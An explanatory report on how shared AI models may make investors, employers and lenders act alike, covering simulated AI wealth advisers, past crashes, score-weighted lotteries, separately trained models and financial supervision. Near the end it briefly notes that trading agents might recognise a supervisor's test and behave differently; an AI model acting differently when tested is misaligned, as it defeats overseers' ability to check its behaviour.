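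Chatbots may also make investors better informed. Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that greater use was associated with more informed trading, but also with shares being harder to trade cheaply. Hirshleifer and his co-authors found that on Seeking Alpha, which publishes investment analysis, AI use was associated with less disagreement and more informative trading by small investors. On WallStreetBets, a forum known for speculation, AI use tended to increase after surges in buying, and higher volume and volatility followed. Investors may agree more because they know more, so less disagreement is not always harmful.

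There is less evidence about professional investors. *AI turns Wall Street into a herd* (Hoffman, 2026) argues that AI undermines Wall Street's tradition of rewarding people who make money differently from everyone else. A Chinese news item, 华尔街见闻's *当投资者都用AI解读新闻，3年行情6周就走完了*, attributes to the technology investor Gavin Baker the much stronger claim that both small investors and institutions give news to Claude at once, and that 90% of the money follows its interpretation. The item offers no data, and Klement (2026), in *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, doubts that AI-driven investment accounts for a large share of trading yet.

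*ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study that found a narrower convergence. Since ChatGPT's release, small investors' trading around earnings calls has looked more like that of institutions. This could be because they use the same model, or because small investors have become better at understanding the same facts. Telling these explanations apart would require records of which model each investor consulted, which the outage studies don't have.

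## Automated wealth advisers that sell at the same time

An automated wealth adviser invests a client's savings, and it may limit losses by selling when prices fall or swing widely. This can protect one client, but if many clients' advisers sell on the same day, each sale lowers the price the others get. Similar simultaneous selling hurt investors in 1987 and 2007, long before they had language models.

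### Two earlier rushes to sell

In the 1980s, some large US investors used portfolio insurance, a strategy in which a computer model calculated how to divide money between stocks and cash, with more in cash as stock prices fell. A typical model required an investor to sell over 20% of a stock portfolio after a 10% fall in the market, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated the October 1987 stock market crash for the US government. Investors had $60–90 billion in such strategies that month.

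Bad trade figures and a plan to end tax breaks for takeovers set off a fall of about 10% in stock prices between Wednesday, 14 October, and Friday, 16 October. By then portfolio insurers, the firms that ran the strategy, should have sold at least $12 billion of stock according to their models, but they had sold less than $4 billion. On Monday they sold about $5.8 billion more, mostly through stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade a basket of stocks at a set price on a later date. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying shares, which pushed down prices on the stock exchange too. The Dow Jones index fell 22.6% that day.

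There were too few buyers. Following the models would have meant selling $20–30 billion of shares over the whole episode. The New York Stock Exchange had firms called specialists, whose job was to keep trading orderly, partly by buying when others wouldn't, but at the start of Monday they could afford at most $3 billion of shares. The strategy depended on shares being as easy to sell as usual, which was true only if other insured investors weren't selling too. The task force called this an "illusion of liquidity".

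Regulators disagreed about how much of the crash portfolio insurance explains. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, notes that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, considered it only one of many sources of selling. The acting head of the futures regulator said that the trading records didn't fit the theory of a downward spiral. The task force's own figures leave some room for doubt, because the insurers' sales made up only about 14% of Monday's trading in stocks and futures. But other traders had guessed that the insurers would have to sell and sold ahead of them, so the strategy's influence was probably larger than its share of the trades.

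In August 2007, several hedge funds lost money because they had similar holdings. They used statistical models to buy some stocks and bet against others in roughly equal amounts, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them. On 7 and 8 August, their losses were unprecedented, although the market moved little. The press reported losses of 5% to 30% for the month to date.

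Khandani and Lo (2007) suggest in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* that one or more large portfolios had to close their positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage investments. This moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions to reduce risk, which caused further losses. Many of the price changes reversed on 10 August, so the trades, rather than bad news about the companies, had probably caused them.

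Traders willing to take the other side also seem to have disappeared. In a second study with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) simulated a strategy of buying stocks that had just fallen and selling those that had just risen, which is roughly how a firm earns money by standing ready to trade. The strategy was normally profitable but lost money on 6 and 7 August. Khandani and Lo suspect that some hedge funds stopped trading this way on 8 August, when others most needed them to continue. They had no access to the funds' records and call their account speculative.

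Investors following the same rule helped bring down the whole market in 1987, and investors with the same holdings distorted the prices of particular stocks in 2007. AI advisers could cause either kind of damage.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

Kohli built a model to find out which kind to expect. Each simulated client has an agent that runs on one provider's foundation model. Every trading day has four steps:

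1. Each agent forms views about how well different stocks will do. A view combines something common to all providers' models, something specific to the client's provider and something specific to the client. Agents also expect recent returns to continue.
2. If the client talks to the agent that day, the agent uses its view to update the client's target portfolio. Clients talk to their agents more often after large price moves.
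3. The agent checks the client's risk. Half the agents have a volatility target, which means that they reduce stock holdings when recent price swings become too large. Separately, 30% have a loss limit, which halves the holdings once a portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak.
4. The agent makes any trades it needs at once, and the agents' combined orders move prices.

The agents are simple programs that follow these rules, not language models. They trade 20 stocks whose returns, before the effect of the agents' trades, come from the records of real US companies between 1990 and 2022. A stock's price moves with the square root of the agents' net orders that the market hasn't yet absorbed, so four times as much selling lowers the price only twice as far. Falling prices also increase measured volatility, which can lead agents to sell more.

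### How many independent investors there are

In a large market, the agents' views carry as much information as those of

1 / [(1−h)(ρₓ + (1−ρₓ)H)]

independent investors. H is the concentration index, which is the probability that two randomly chosen clients have the same provider. ρₓ is the share of the variation in models' views that is common to all providers. h is the share of the variation in clients' views that comes from their own circumstances.

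The formula follows from comparing two clients. If they have the same provider, their views have a correlation of 1−h. If they have different providers, the correlation is (1−h)ρₓ. Averaging the two cases by how often they occur gives the expression in the square brackets. Kohli's values of 0.48 for ρₓ and 0.4 for h then lead to the effective numbers mentioned earlier:

| Clients' providers | H | Average correlation | Effective number of investors |
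|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer market shares | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Business market shares | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Perfect diversity | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The value of ρₓ comes from Ross and colleagues' small set of trading models. The value of h matters more, but Kohli gives no source for it. In other simulations, Kohli lets h range from 0.2 to 0.9, which at consumer market shares gives between 1.5 and 12 independent investors. How far the advice reflects each client's situation can therefore matter much more than the number of providers.

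### Shared views and simultaneous sales

In Kohli's simulations, the concentration of providers did not make market-wide falls worse. Kohli measures these falls by a tail loss, the five-day fall due to the agents' trading that is exceeded only 1% of the time. At consumer market shares, the tail loss rose from 0.62% when agents held 1% of the market to 1.41% when they held 5% and 2.16% when they held 15%. The similarity of the agents' views made little difference, but when agents acted more boldly on their views, the tail loss was larger with independent views (2.05%) than with a single provider (1.44%).

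This is because agents mostly act on their views by moving money between stocks. An agent with a favorable view of one company sells shares in another to buy shares in the first, so clients with the same view crowd into the same stocks without leaving the market. When Kohli made agents bolder, the measure of extreme price distortions in individual stocks rose from 3.90% to 4.85%, while the tail loss for the whole market hardly changed, a pattern of damage similar to that of August 2007.

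Risk rules can make agents sell at the same time even when they disagree about particular companies. When the market becomes more volatile, every agent with a volatility target measures the same increase, and many of them sell. Kohli compared the agents with an older kind of automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, with the reviews spread over different days. The AI agents' tail loss was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large. The exact ratio is uncertain, because at a 5% market share the margin of error extends almost down to no difference.

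Kohli also simulated 240 markets with randomly chosen settings and tried to predict the tail loss in the second half of each from measurements in the first half. Provider concentration did not help predict the loss. An index that combined the size of swings in agents' orders, market volatility and the effect of orders on prices explained 56% of the variation. Ordinary volatility would have been a poor warning sign, since it rose only from an annualized 19.5% to 19.7% even when agents held 15% of the market.

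The slight benefit of concentration depends on the square-root rule. Suppose shared views have left one stock with four units of excess buying and another with four units of excess selling, so the first is priced 2 points too high and the second 2 points too low. If a risk rule makes agents sell one more unit of each, the first has three units of excess buying and the second five units of excess selling, and their prices fall by 0.27 and 0.24 points. Without the earlier imbalance, each price would have fallen by 1 point. Kohli found no clear effect of concentration when price changes were proportional to orders, so a shared model cannot be relied on to cushion a crash.

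The claim that concentration does no harm to the whole market also seems to rest on the assumption that ordinary views in the model vary separately from stock to stock, so they largely cancel out across the market. A real AI model could produce pessimistic forecasts for all stocks at once, for example by misinterpreting a central bank's announcement. Its clients would then sell the whole market, and the provider's share would matter a great deal.

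### One compromised provider

A further test shows this. Kohli fed agents five days of false pessimism, as a hacked data source might, and compared each market with an identical one that had no false information. When all providers received it, the agents pushed the market down by 1.2–1.3%, whether one provider dominated or ten had equal shares. When only one provider was compromised, the damage depended on its size:

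| Compromised provider's share of clients | Fall in the market |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.05% |
| 40% | 0.67% |
| 10% | 0.19% |

Dividing clients among ten providers therefore makes the worst single-provider failure much smaller. But it gives attackers ten targets instead of one, so small failures could become more common.

### What reduced the selling

Kohli tested several remedies with agents holding 5% of the market, using the same simulated clients and price histories with and without each remedy:

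| Change | Effect on the tail loss |
|---|---|
| Clients divided equally among ten providers | +0.2% |
| Much more personal advice | +6% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' combined daily trading | −35% |
| Risk rules with varied settings | −52% |
| Slower trades, trading limit and varied settings together | −63% |

The paired design makes these percentages more reliable than the size of the tail loss, which was 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another with apparently the same settings. The limit took effect when the agents' combined orders passed 20% of normal daily volume, and then held them to 10%. It applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two remedies. The combination had no measurable cost to clients, and it still cut the tail loss by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions.

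The best single remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the targets cut the tail loss by 65%, while slowing trades cut it by 19%. Agents that trade slowly still all see the same rise in volatility, but clients with different targets respond to it differently. When every agent had a loss limit instead, slowing trades cut the tail loss by 34%, because these limits lead to large, sudden sales. Varying the limits had no clear effect.

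The 0.2% for provider diversity is less informative than it looks. In Kohli's model, a client's risk rule doesn't depend on the provider, and all agents estimate risk in the same way, so moving clients to other providers can't make their rules more varied. In practice, an adviser might use its foundation model to choose the rule. A mix of providers would then bring some variety of rules, unless the models all suggested the same loss limit, such as 15%. Nobody seems to have measured how much the models' suggestions differ, but it would be fairly easy to do by asking several models to write risk rules for the same clients.

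Kohli's assumption that half the agents have a volatility target and 30% a loss limit is just as important. The figures draw on research about professional investment strategies, not records of what AI advisers do. If few clients had automatic rules, the remedies would have much less simultaneous selling to prevent.

### Replaying the crash of 2020

Kohli replayed the 20 stocks' actual returns and added the agents' effect on prices to see how the agents would have behaved in real crises. In early 2020, when Covid-19 reached Western markets, these stocks fell 39.7% from their peak. With agents holding 10% of the market, the fall would have been 8.58 percentage points deeper, or about 48% in total. With the three remedies combined, the extra fall would have been 2.52 percentage points, though with a margin of error of 2.63 points.

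Agents did the most harm in fast crashes, but they made the 2008 fall about 1.5 percentage points shallower because they sold early and bought back some shares before prices reached the bottom. They made almost no difference in 2022.

The 2020 figure may be too high because the recorded prices already include sales by real investors with similar rules. Kohli cites an estimate that investors had up to $2 trillion in strategies that manage volatility. If some of that money moved to AI advisers, their sales would replace sales in the historical record, but the replay adds the agents' sales to them. The simulation also has no investors who wait for a crash and then buy. Kohli accepts that these investors could have limited the fall. Traders who sold ahead of the agents could have deepened it.

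These results come from one independent researcher's simulation, and nobody can yet check many of its settings against real trading by AI advisers. Kohli has released the code and data, so others can at least test different assumptions. The distinction between shared views and simultaneous sales seems likely to hold under other assumptions, since it follows from the difference between switching stocks and leaving the market. The figures of 63% and 858 basis points are much less certain.

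### When sellers anticipate one another

Kohli's agents do not account for what other agents are about to do. Such expectations are central to Danielsson and Uthemann's model in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2025), in which financial institutions hit by a shock must decide whether to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. Each institution has more reason to run if it expects others to, which economists call strategic complementarity.

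Suppose two funds hold the same asset. Keeping it is worth 100 to a fund if the other also keeps it, but 60 if the other sells. Selling is worth 95 if the other fund keeps the asset and 80 if both sell. A fund should then sell if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to sell, even though both would be better off if neither sold.

In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, AI gives institutions more precise information, often from the same data, and lets them act on it faster. Each institution can then be more confident about what the others will do. This is reassuring on most days, when everyone can see that there is no reason to run, but in a crisis it can lead everyone to run at once. The more institutions use AI, the milder the shock needed to set off a run. Kohli's simulations similarly show calm ordinary days and worse extreme ones, although their results come from fixed rules rather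 than strategy.

Speed matters in both accounts. In 1987, portfolio insurers had made less than a third of the required sales by the Friday before the crash, so they were still selling the following week. On Tuesday afternoon, many companies announced share buybacks, which helped turn the market around. Kohli's agents complete their sales the same day. If agents did this across a large part of the market, they could finish selling before anyone had arranged to buy.

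Slowing the agents down is therefore attractive, but it may work less well if other traders can exploit the delay. Kohli's simulation spreads each trade over five days, and nobody exploits this. In 1987, traders could see that portfolio insurers had fallen behind with their sales, and some sold first in the hope of buying back at a lower price. A fund that knew how AI advisers staged their trades could do the same. Varied risk rules might work better, because they make it harder to predict how much the advisers will sell and when.

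## Ways to keep decision-makers different

Some remedies change what agents see or how their owners set them up. Giving copies of a model different roles in a prediction market made them more independent. Freight buyers spread out across carriers when they could see how much spare capacity each carrier had, and varying the risk rules that wealth advisers followed reduced simultaneous selling. Other proposals would add randomness to decisions, train models to make different mistakes, or regulate the companies that supply many firms.

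### Lotteries weighted by score

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) develops Creel's suggestion that employers should leave some screening decisions to chance. Its argument covers scarce goods that are hard to divide, such as jobs, kidneys and places on training schemes.

The moral part comes from the philosopher John Broome. A person has a claim to a good if fairness gives a reason for them to have it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, a lottery is fairer than a rule that picks one of them, because the loser at least had a chance. Broome thinks it implausible that this chance should vanish as soon as one claim is slightly weaker. He therefore favours a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims have better odds but every claim has some chance.

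An employer who always picks the applicants with the highest scores treats a score of 0.51 as reliably better than 0.49, although the data rarely supports such precision. If many employers use the same scores, they make the same mistakes about the same applicants.

In the simplest weighted lottery, an applicant's chance of each place is their score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw. Suppose three employers share an algorithm, and each can interview one of the same four applicants. The scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, and each is an accurate estimate of the chance that an interview would lead to a job offer. The scores add up to 2, so the applicants' chances of any one interview are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. The average results are:

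| How each employer chooses | Interviews that lead to an offer | Applicants rejected by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 80% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery among all four | 63% | 1.8 |
| Weighted lottery between the top two | 75% | 2.3 |

The lottery among all four gets 1.2 more applicants an interview but lowers accuracy by 17 percentage points. The lottery between the top two, which Jain and colleagues call a partial lottery, achieves nearly two-thirds of that gain with just over a quarter of the loss of accuracy. An employer with more places would fill some from the top of the list and the rest by lottery among the people nearest the cut-off.

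Each employer has to draw separately. If a vendor made one draw for all three, the winner would get every interview and the other three applicants would get none, as if there had been no lottery.

Jain and colleagues simulated several decision-makers who scored applicants almost identically and each chose a quarter of them. With three or more decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by 2% cut the share of applicants rejected everywhere by over 20%.

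They also used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people. They imagined a support programme with room for a quarter of these people, meant for those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. When the programme took the people with the highest predicted risk, 63.3% of them were in this target group, compared with 44% of everyone in the records. A lottery for half the places lowered the programme's share by 0.8 points. That is about 4% of the models' advantage over choosing entirely at random, which seems a small loss.

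A lottery can lower accuracy even less if it is based on the model's uncertainty. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different random samples of the data. Anyone whom all 11 ranked in the top quarter got a place, and the others had a chance proportional to the number of models that ranked them there. With random forests, a common type of model, this method left 32% of places to chance and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 points for a lottery of the same size around the cut-off. With decision trees, which disagreed with one another much more, the losses were 1.4 points with this method and 4.0 with the lottery around the cut-off.

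### When better candidates lose to chance

In the example with four applicants, the strongest would get all three interviews without a lottery, but has a 22% chance of getting none with the full lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected to Broome that a weighted lottery can be very unfair when claims differ greatly. Jain and colleagues illustrate this with two patients who need the same kidney, one with a 99% chance of survival and the other with a 1% chance. They accept the objection and answer it with partial lotteries.

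That answer weakens the argument from claims. Someone just below the group in the draw has no chance, even though their claim is nearly as strong as that of the last person included. Broome's argument was supposed to rule this out, but a partial lottery only moves the sharp cut-off further down the list. The argument from uncertainty holds up better, because it justifies random selection only where the scores can't reliably separate people.

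How much a lottery helps also depends on what the decision-makers are giving out. One person can get several interviews, so a lottery moves second and third interviews from the strongest applicants to people who would have had none. But a person can take only one job, so a lottery for jobs would mostly change which applicants go without one, as Hedden and Raghavan's reply about monoculture implies.

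Employers have little reason to start a lottery on their own, since they would bear the loss of accuracy and applicants would get most of the benefit. But employers might learn how people with lower scores perform by interviewing a few of them, which would partly address Hedden and Raghavan's worry that a shared system stops learning about the people it rejects.

Some public schools and medical schools have used lotteries to admit students, and some health services have used them to ration Covid-19 treatments. Jain and colleagues would not use lotteries in criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant separately and nothing scarce is at stake. They also do not think inconsistent human decisions are a substitute for a lottery, because human biases often concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

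### Training models to fail on different people

A vendor could train its clients' models so that they rarely misjudge the same person, instead of adding chance after a model has scored people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far this is possible when the vendor has only one dataset. In the paper's setup, a single learner trains k models for k firms. Each model must be accurate, and the chance that all k are wrong about the same person should be small.

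The paper distinguishes two sources of error. A model may misjudge someone because its training data happened to be unrepresentative, in which case retraining on the same data helps little. It may also misjudge someone because of random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so the vendor can retrain the model with a new seed.

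The main theorem applies to training methods that are replicable. This means that if the vendor keeps the seed but draws a new sample of data from the same population, the decision about any given person changes with a probability of at most ρ (here not an error correlation). Such consistency sounds like the opposite of what is needed. But if the data hardly affects the decision, most errors must come from the seed, which the vendor can change for every client. The proof has four steps:

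1. For one person, imagine a table with a row for every seed and a column for every possible sample of data. Each cell records whether the resulting model judges the person correctly. Because the method is replicable, nearly all the cells in a typical row are the same.
2. Suppose the method misjudges this person with probability q, which is below a half. In a row that is mostly wrong, more than half the cells are errors, so at most a fraction 2q of the rows can be mostly wrong.
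3. The vendor's actual data is one column. With a probability of at least 1 − √ρ, no more than a fraction √ρ of the cells in that column differ from the usual result in their row.
4. In such a column, at most a fraction 2q + √ρ of the seeds produce a model that misjudges the person. If the vendor trains k models with fresh seeds, the chance that all of them do so is at most

(2q + √ρ)^k

Suppose q is 10%, ρ is 0.0001, and the vendor has five clients. With a probability of at least 99%, the vendor's data is good enough that the chance of all five models misjudging the person is at most 0.04%. If the clients shared one model, the chance would be 10%.

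However, replicable methods need a lot of data. The amount grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 100 million in this example. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend the simpler approach of training each client's model on separate data, unless the vendor needs replicability for another reason. The probability that five such models would all misjudge the person is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and they would need only five times as much data as one model.

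A vendor that can't collect more data could split what it has between models, but each model would then be less accurate. Suppose one model trained on all the data is wrong about 5% of people, and two models trained on half each are each wrong about 10%. If everyone is equally hard to judge, both models are wrong about only 1% of people, so splitting sharply reduces the number rejected by mistake everywhere. But if the errors all concern a fifth of the people, whom each model gets wrong half the time, both are wrong about 5%. Splitting then makes each model less accurate without reducing the number rejected by mistake everywhere. Cohen and colleagues cite a theorem that favours splitting, but it assumes that one of the rules the models could learn fits the data perfectly. They acknowledge that without this assumption the benefit depends on how far the models' errors overlap.

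### What separate training can't fix

Changing the random seed does not help people who are missing from the training data. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background. A sample of 1,000 qualified applicants will include none of these people 37% of the time, and every model trained on that sample may reject them. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of missing them falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

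A shared foundation model causes a similar problem. Suppose half of all possible foundation models, after a firm adapts them, lead it to misjudge a particular applicant 40% of the time, and the other half never do. If five firms each adapt an independently made foundation model, the chance that all five misjudge the applicant is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. If they share one and adapt it separately, the chance is half of 0.4⁵, or 0.5%, 16 times as high. Repeating only the adaptation generally can't remove a weakness in the foundation model, which limits what firms that rent a model can do for themselves.

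The theory also assumes that one organisation trains all the models and gives each firm a different one. A vendor such as pymetrics could do this without any contact between the 156 employers it serves. Rival vendors would find it harder, because each knows only its own models. Competition could also undo the arrangement, much as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem. A client given a weaker model for the sake of variety might move to a vendor that offers everyone its best one. Sellers who profit from overcharging the same customers, as in Jo and Creel's pricing model, would have even less reason to ask for models that make different mistakes.

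Cohen and colleagues support their results with proofs, not experiments. The proofs cover yes-or-no decisions that have a correct answer, such as whether an applicant is qualified. Extending them to prices or trades would take further work, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a price.

### Official warnings in finance

Financial regulators have worried about shared models for years. In 2020 Gary Gensler, then at MIT, and Lily Bailey warned that deep learning could make financial firms depend on similar models and data. Gensler repeated the warning in 2023 as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that many firms might act alike because they relied on the same base model or data supplier. He thought a resulting crisis was nearly unavoidable. He also noted that regulators would find this hard to prevent because they mostly supervise firms one at a time,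 while the danger comes from the models and data that firms share.

*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), from the European Central Bank (ECB), warned that widespread AI use could increase herding and that concentrated suppliers could become too big to fail. In November 2026, the ECB published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that institutions using the same technology could face shared risks even if they used it for different tasks. It recommended collecting better information on how firms use AI, supervising the most important providers more closely, and adapting market safeguards and supervisors' skills to the new risks.

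A shared provider can break down or be attacked, so that many firms lose a service at once, or it can work normally and give them all the same bad advice. Much of the official concern is about breakdowns and attacks. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), for instance, treats heavy reliance on a few providers as an operational risk. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors about the risks of frontier AI. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that he urged firms to prepare for simultaneous disruption through shared technology. Backup systems would help during such a disruption, but a backup that runs the same model would repeat the same bad advice.

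### What supervisors can measure

The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) gives the fullest account of what supervisors know. It draws on 28 survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collect data on AI adoption by financial firms, usually by questionnaire. Fewer than half do so every year, and none do so more often. A provider can replace a model several times between two rounds of data collection.

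Supervisors can also find out a fair amount about suppliers by asking what share of a firm's AI applications come from outside, keeping registers of critical services and collecting reports of breakdowns. Public sources such as patents, job advertisements and business surveys give a rough idea of how quickly AI is spreading, but they rarely show what a firm uses it for.

Very few authorities collect data on whether AI makes markets move together. The FSB says that direct measures, such as stress tests of AI models or records of how the models interact, are not yet available. It suggests substitutes, including studies that relate AI use to price movements, such as early research on ChatGPT outages. It also notes that there is still little evidence that AI-driven correlations have affected markets.

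The suggestion most relevant to monoculture is to count how many financial firms use each popular pre-trained model. This would be a real improvement on counting suppliers, but the count could mislead in several ways:

- **Labels.** When firms modify an outside model, some report it as a third party's and others as their own. A survey could therefore record two agents with the same base model as unrelated.
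- **Size.** Ten small funds that share a model may matter less than one large bank that uses it alone.
- **Activity.** In Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulations, one model's share of orders more than tripled after a change in how a company worded its news, although the number of agents stayed the same.
- **Type of AI.** Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes ECB simulations that compared language models with traders trained by trial and error. The language models acted less in step, but less predictably.

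A supervisor could avoid some of these problems by testing behaviour directly. It could send the same invented news to the largest firms' trading agents, have them respond in a simulated market and compare their orders. Unlike a questionnaire, this would show how similarly the agents behave, even when they run on models from rival companies that make the same mistakes. However, the agents might recognise the test and behave differently, and an invented crisis may not resemble the next real one.

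### Rules for critical suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets EU authorities designate technology suppliers as critical to finance and then inspect them. The first list, in November 2025, included 19 companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It still covered some AI models indirectly, because the big cloud companies sell access to them and Google develops its own. In Britain, the Treasury has been able to designate critical suppliers since January 2025, but a year later it had not designated any.

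Both regimes are mainly about resilience. They can require a supplier to test its systems, report incidents and plan for failures. A supplier could meet every requirement and still give thousands of investment firms the same mistaken reading of a central bank's announcement. Better oversight might increase monoculture slightly if firms came to see designated suppliers as the safe choice.

The FSB can't impose rules because its decisions are not binding. In October 2026 it issued 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). AI will be one of the FSB's priorities for 2027, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). But the concern it describes is the rapid growth of debt to pay for AI investment, which is a different risk from shared models.

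### Naming the base model

No financial rule seems to require firms to tell supervisors which base model each of their agents uses. The EU act comes closest, because it makes financial firms keep a register of their technology contracts, including important subcontractors. A model developer may appear there, but the register is organised by supplier and contract, not by model version. If a fund hires a software company whose product runs on a rented model, the fund may not know when the model changes.

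A more useful record would link each order an agent places to the exact model and version it was using, and would include the date of each change. DX Terminal Pro's operator could link its agents' trades to a Qwen model because it ran all the agents itself. An ordinary exchange has no such record, so after a sudden fall in prices nobody could quickly tell whether most sellers had used the same model.

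Information about which models firms use would be safer with supervisors than with the public. A trader who knew that half the market used one model could test the model's reactions privately and sell before those firms did. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, institutions that can predict one another more confidently may also all run at once in a crisis.

Disclosure would identify copies of the same model much more reliably than it could establish that agents make decisions independently. Agents with different base models may still share many errors, as Hossain and colleagues found, so a supervisor whose records showed a variety of models would also have to test how the agents behave.
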